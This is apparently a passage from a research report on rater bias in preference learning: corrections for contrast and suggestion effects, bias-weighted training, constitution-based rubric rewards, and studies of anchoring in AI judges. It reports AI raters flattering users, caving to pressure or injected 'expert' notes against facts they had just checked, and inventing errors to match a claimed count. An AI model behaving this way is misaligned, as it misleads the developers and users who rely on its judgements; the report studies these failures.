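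The correction may not be worth the trouble for careful raters. With the c of 0.03 found among the good translation raters, it would typically change a score by less than a point on a 100-point scale. A bad estimate of c can also do harm. In short batches, the regression can show a contrast effect that doesn't exist, and correcting for it would add a dependence on the previous item.

The correction would be most useful when every rater saw the same order, because averaging their ratings doesn't remove the error. But c is also hardest to estimate in that case, since each item always follows the same neighbour. To estimate it, the analyst would need independent quality scores or a small extra batch of ratings in random order.

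A similar correction should work for suggested winners in preference pairs. The developer can add a term b × s to the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, much like the earlier term for a rater's belief. Here b is how strongly suggestions sway raters, and s is 1 if the software suggested A, −1 if it suggested B and 0 if it made no suggestion. Suppose the answers are equally good, b is 0.8 and the software suggested A. A then wins 69% of the votes. The ordinary formula would give A a reward 0.8 higher than B, but with the added term the two rewards are equal. To estimate b, the developer needs some pairs with randomly chosen suggestions. Otherwise, if the software tends to suggest the better answer, the estimate of b may include some of the real difference in quality, and the correction would remove that difference from the rewards.

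### Giving suspicious choices less weight

Horter and colleagues try to reduce the effect of bias during training, without asking raters to do anything differently. An AI rater reads the prompt, both answers and the human's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A formula converts D into a weight:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The logistic function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The threshold θ is the value of D at which a choice gets a weight of 0.5, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. Horter and colleagues chose both by testing different values on separate validation data. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a choice with a D of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05.

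During training, β multiplies the difference between the two rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. When β is close to zero, the formula predicts a nearly 50–50 choice whatever the rewards are, so the reward model learns almost nothing from the pair. Suppose three raters chose the biased answer, each with a D of 0.5, and one chose the correct answer, with a D of 0.3. If the two answers start with equal rewards, the three biased choices have a combined weight of about 0.14, against 0.95 for the correct one, so training favors the correct answer even though only one rater chose it.

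The table gives the share of correct answers from the trained model. Before any training, it got 42.4% right.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Ordinary training | Training with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Assigning weights at random didn't help, so the improvement depends on which choices get less weight. It also depends on D reflecting the answer the rater chose, not just the question. In a smaller dataset, training with weights based only on how likely the question was to trigger a bias produced 9.4% correct answers, no better than ordinary training. Those weights reduce the influence of raters who avoided the bias as much as that of raters who showed it.

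These results come from textbook bias questions with simulated labels, and the method has not been tested on real raters. The questions also make bias unusually easy to spot, because each has one correct answer and one typical mistake. An AI rater that can identify the biased answer has nearly solved the question. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random weights. A comparison with a model trained on the AI rater's own choices would show whether the human labels added anything.

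The method also depends on the AI rater recognising each type of bias. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types the rater identified with more than 85% accuracy. The gain was at most one point for the four types where the rater's accuracy was below 55%. Horter and colleagues reversed the rater's scores for types where it was consistently wrong, using 20 labelled examples of each type. Real preference pairs don't come sorted by type of bias, so a developer couldn't easily do the same.

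An AI rater often can't detect a human rater's bias from the pair of answers alone. The pair doesn't include the very bad answer that the human scored a minute earlier, or what she already believed about reheated rice. The AI rater could detect a choice that looks like a common reasoning error, but a choice shaped by an anchor or a prior belief may look sensible. Developers might get better estimates by giving it the rating logs and belief codes described in the earlier sections on detection.

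Horter and colleagues worry that the method is paternalistic because it lets a language model decide what people really prefer despite their explicit feedback. They respond that the method applies only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for a probability puzzle with a correct answer, but much weaker for questions of value, where an AI rater could label an unpopular opinion as biased and the developer would silently discount everyone who holds it.

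### Rewarding explicit criteria

Another approach is to restrict what the reward model can learn. An ordinary reward model takes the whole answer as input and can reward any feature that predicts the raters' choices, including unwanted ones. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the reward from a rubric. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI rater scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. They fit the weights to a set of preference rankings, which in this case also came from AI models.

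The rubric's weights make some biases visible. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted the rubric to the preferences of Google's Gemma model, the criterion for sycophancy got a positive weight, even though the constitution the model was supposed to follow discourages sycophancy. The developer can see this preference and change the weight to a penalty, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would be spread across millions of parameters.

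The researchers tested the penalty by asking trained models to rate the same poem or mathematical solution twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A larger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models tested. It also reduced the difference for written arguments, which weren't in the training data, though some difference remained.

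The rubric can also block a bias that nobody has noticed. In a separate experiment, models recommended one of two jobs to a person whose name and pronouns indicated their gender. Gaebler and colleagues changed some preference labels to favour stereotypical recommendations. Models trained with ordinary reward models learned the stereotype and applied it to film recommendations too. Models trained with the rubric changed little as the researchers added more bias to the labels.

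The rubric has a criterion for whether people are treated differently because of their gender, but none for which gender benefits. The reward model therefore can't directly learn that women should get the stereotypically female job. It could still learn some of the bias if another criterion is related to the stereotype.

The same reasoning suggests how a rubric could limit confirmation bias. Suppose most raters wrongly believe that reheated rice is always poisonous. An ordinary reward model can learn to reward answers that say so. If a rubric instead has criteria for accuracy, clarity and warnings about risk, the raters' belief can only change the weights on these criteria. It might still raise the weight on warnings and make the trained model too cautious about food in general. The rubric also offers much less protection if the people who score accuracy share this belief. An AI rater could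 score the answers instead, but its scores would reflect any biases of its own.

Gaebler and colleagues chose the best answers from a fixed set and trained the models to imitate them. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which makes any flaw in the reward matter more, and they warn that a model could exploit behaviour the rubric leaves out. Lamparth and colleagues, who showed that a penalty on length can produce overconfidence, surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference learning. None came with enough evidence that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting. They recommend optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then checking the new answers for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

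## Do AI raters avoid these biases?

AI raters show anchoring too, and some of their behaviour resembles confirmation bias, though the size of the effects varies a lot between models and tasks. This matters because AI raters now do much of the scoring in training, and some of the remedies in the previous section rely on them. The evidence comes from experiments that tested the models' judgements but did not train another model on the biased ratings.

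### Showing a model an earlier score

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Ante Kapetanovic and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. A second version also described the text as a revision. A third added an attempt number and a randomly chosen prior score below the pass mark of 4. The researchers attempted 192,000 evaluations.

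The table compares the third version with the first.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in share of passes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

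Scores fell in seven of the eight models, and Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. Scores changed most for the smallest of the three Llama models and least for the middle one, so model size doesn't explain the differences.

### Is the drop anchoring?

Some of the drop may be a reasonable response to the prompt. Every prior score was failing, and the prompt presented it as real. A model could infer that someone had rejected an earlier draft and look harder for faults in this one.

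If the models were anchoring, a prior score of 1 should lower ratings more than a prior score of 3.9. Two follow-up tests on GPT-4.1 did not show this pattern. In a creative-writing task, the average score it gave was 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt added a prior score. The size of that prior score made almost no difference. Kapetanovic and colleagues also found that the probability GPT-4.1 gave to the digit 4 rose from 7% to about 100% when the prompt included a prior score, whatever its value. This looks more like a reaction to a failed earlier attempt than anchoring on a number.

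In a summarisation task, however, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's own score by 0.27 points. People gave a similar weight, about a quarter, to Bahník's slot-machine numbers, but unlike GPT-4.1, they could see that the numbers were random.

A test with high prior scores would help separate these two explanations. Anchoring should then raise the ratings of mediocre texts, while suspicion of rejected drafts gives no reason to raise them.

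### Wrong labels, warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 human-labelled items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when the prompt left out the classifier's label, 23.0% when it left out the label but called the item a revision, and 11.3% when it included the wrong label. Calling the item a revision therefore can't explain the drop.

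The older classifier had labelled the other 219 items correctly. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label for each of these, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 items it had labelled correctly on its own, it switched 17 to the wrong label in the prompt.

The researchers tried giving the model two extra instructions, one to analyse each criterion step by step and the other to disregard earlier scores and revision history.

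| Extra instruction | Drop in score, summarisation task | Drop in accuracy, 219 campaign items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 7.8 points |
| Reason step by step | 0.63 | 5.5 points |
| Disregard earlier scores | 0.46 | 0.0 points |

The warning worked on the labels but not fully on the scores. In the summarisation task, it cut the effect of each extra point in the prior score from 0.27 to about zero, but the overall drop remained. GPT-4.1 may therefore have had two biases, a pull toward the prior score and a general tendency to score resubmitted work lower, with the warning removing only the first. This is a guess from one model and one text, but it would also explain why the two follow-up tests disagreed.

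### Numeric anchors in newer models

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, pairs of management decisions that differed only in a biasing detail. All seven models' answers shifted toward a numeric anchor, by an average of 16% of the scale. More reasoning didn't reduce the effect, although the limit Kraishan set on reasoning only much changed how much Claude reasoned, not the other models. Telling the models to restate the numbers before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but only by about 1.5% of the scale.

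Models, like people, seem to anchor less when they know the subject. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) measures anchoring in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with an index on which 0 means the anchor has no influence and 1 means the answer moves all the way to it. The model scored 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. People score about 0.49. The model's high scores aren't clearly evidence of bias, because a model that knows nothing else about an invented quantity has little reason to ignore the one number it has.

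Proofreading is closer to a rater's work. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages and varied how many errors the prompt claimed there were. When the claimed number rose by four, the GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors. GPT-4o reached one inflated total by reporting four spaces that didn't exist. The prompt stated the number as a fact, so the models may just have been following instructions. The counts from two Gemini models changed by only 0.1 to 0.2, but these models reported too few errors whatever the prompt claimed, so they may not be better at resisting anchors.

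An anchor can also be part of the material a model is judging. *Don't Look at the Numbers*, a 2026 study of visual anchoring, tested six image-scoring models on 700 images with different numbers embedded in them. The size of the anchoring effect varied 4.3-fold between models. Under one prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B returned the embedded number as its score when that number was 2, 4, 6 or 8.

### Earlier items in the same conversation

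Developers often save money by having an AI rater judge many items in one conversation, much as a human rater works through a queue. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

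Up to 3.4 points of that gap could arise without any bias. Each proposal appears once per batch, so after an acceptance the remaining proposals are slightly weaker on average. But Li and Ding fitted a model that accounts for each proposal's quality, and still found that an acceptance made the next one less likely. The same was true of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mathur and colleagues found this pattern among good human raters in yes/no tasks.

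*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) compared the verdicts models gave in a fresh conversation with those they gave after 5 to 50 earlier yes/no judgements. Across 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the most common verdict changed in 15% of cases, though random variation between runs probably accounts for some of this. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model's answers already varied in a fresh conversation.

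Temkit interprets the shift as a pull toward the earlier verdicts, but the reported figures don't clearly support this. By the paper's own formula, a history of mostly "no" answers made "no" less likely. In a follow-up with two models, "yes" became more likely after a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. Earlier verdicts seem to influence later ones, but the direction is uncertain.

### Do AI raters show confirmation bias?

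Confirmation bias is harder to test, because researchers can't easily tell what a model "believed" before it saw the evidence. They can instead have the model form a hypothesis during the task. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a version of Wason's number-rule task. The models often proposed sets of numbers that fitted their current idea instead of trying to disprove it. Prompts that discouraged this raised the share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%. As with Wason's students, testing an idea this way isn't necessarily a bias. On Kraishan's confirmation-bias questions, all seven models leaned the opposite way from people, but there were only five questions and the result wasn't reliable.

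Other studies use the term differently. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) found that six models adapted their answers to a belief the user had stated, even on factual topics, a behavior this report calls sycophancy.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested AI raters that could run code and query databases to check another AI's work. Each rater judged the work once, then again with an added sentence claiming that an expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The added sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. In one case, the rater confirmed that a database contained all 200 required rows, then failed the work anyway.

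Three AI models compared the runs to find out what had gone wrong. They judged that in 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude raters, the rater had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. Brown and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it is closer to anchoring on a suggested label, mixed with trust in an expert. Some of that trust is reasonable, but it is harder to defend when the rater has just checked the facts itself.

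Without a warning, the expert's note overturned 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. A one-line warning reduced these shares to 5% and 12%. By these figures, the warning improves accuracy only if the rater is right more than about 58% of the time on its own. In practice, the threshold would also depend on how often the expert's notes are right.

### Telling a model it made the opposite choice

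Wu adapted the swapped-choice experiment for 15 models. Each model compared two answers from HH-RLHF and explained its choice. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time.

The human raters reported far fewer of the swaps, but the comparison is unfair because the models still had their original choice and explanation in the conversation, while the people saw only the swapped answer. When Wu had the models give only a letter, four of them accepted significantly more of the false claims. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim.

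Social pressure had a much larger effect. In this condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but told it that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time. This figure excludes two of the 15 models because a coding error had mixed the two conditions for them. Most of the models could correct a false claim about their choice, so forgetting can't explain why they gave it up. The experiment doesn't show whether their new choices were worse, and the two answers in many HH-RLHF pairs are close in quality. But if a developer lets people argue with an AI rater about its verdicts, the final verdicts may mostly reflect what those people think.

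### Have researchers tested current models?

The newest models in these experiments are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiments don't include later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so the exact figures may be out of date.

Newer models may still be prone to these biases. In Temkit's experiment, the effect was half as large in GPT-5.2 as in the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. But GPT-5.4 followed Yang's false error counts nearly as closely as the older GPT-4o did, and Brown and colleagues found that more capable raters weren't reliably harder to sway.

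### How AI raters compare with people

A developer can prevent earlier items from influencing an AI rater by starting a new conversation for each item, but can't make a human rater forget the last answer. Starting new conversations costs more because the developer has to resend the instructions each time, but Temkit recommends it for important judgements. AI raters are also easier to test, because a developer can run the same item with and without an anchor, and the first run won't affect the second.

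A fresh conversation doesn't remove a bias built into the model, though, and every copy of the model has the same one. Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

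Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs. Step-by-step reasoning made the panel slightly less independent, lowering the figure to 1.9 votes.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of 21 AI raters to check product labels, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between raters from the same model family and 0.34 between raters from different families. Even an unlimited number of raters would be equivalent to only 1.9 independent raters at a correlation of 0.53, or 2.9 at 0.34.

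Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth four to six votes on the same kind of task. That comparison favours people, because the study treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. If most people shared a mistake, the study would count it as the right answer and mark a model that avoided it as wrong.
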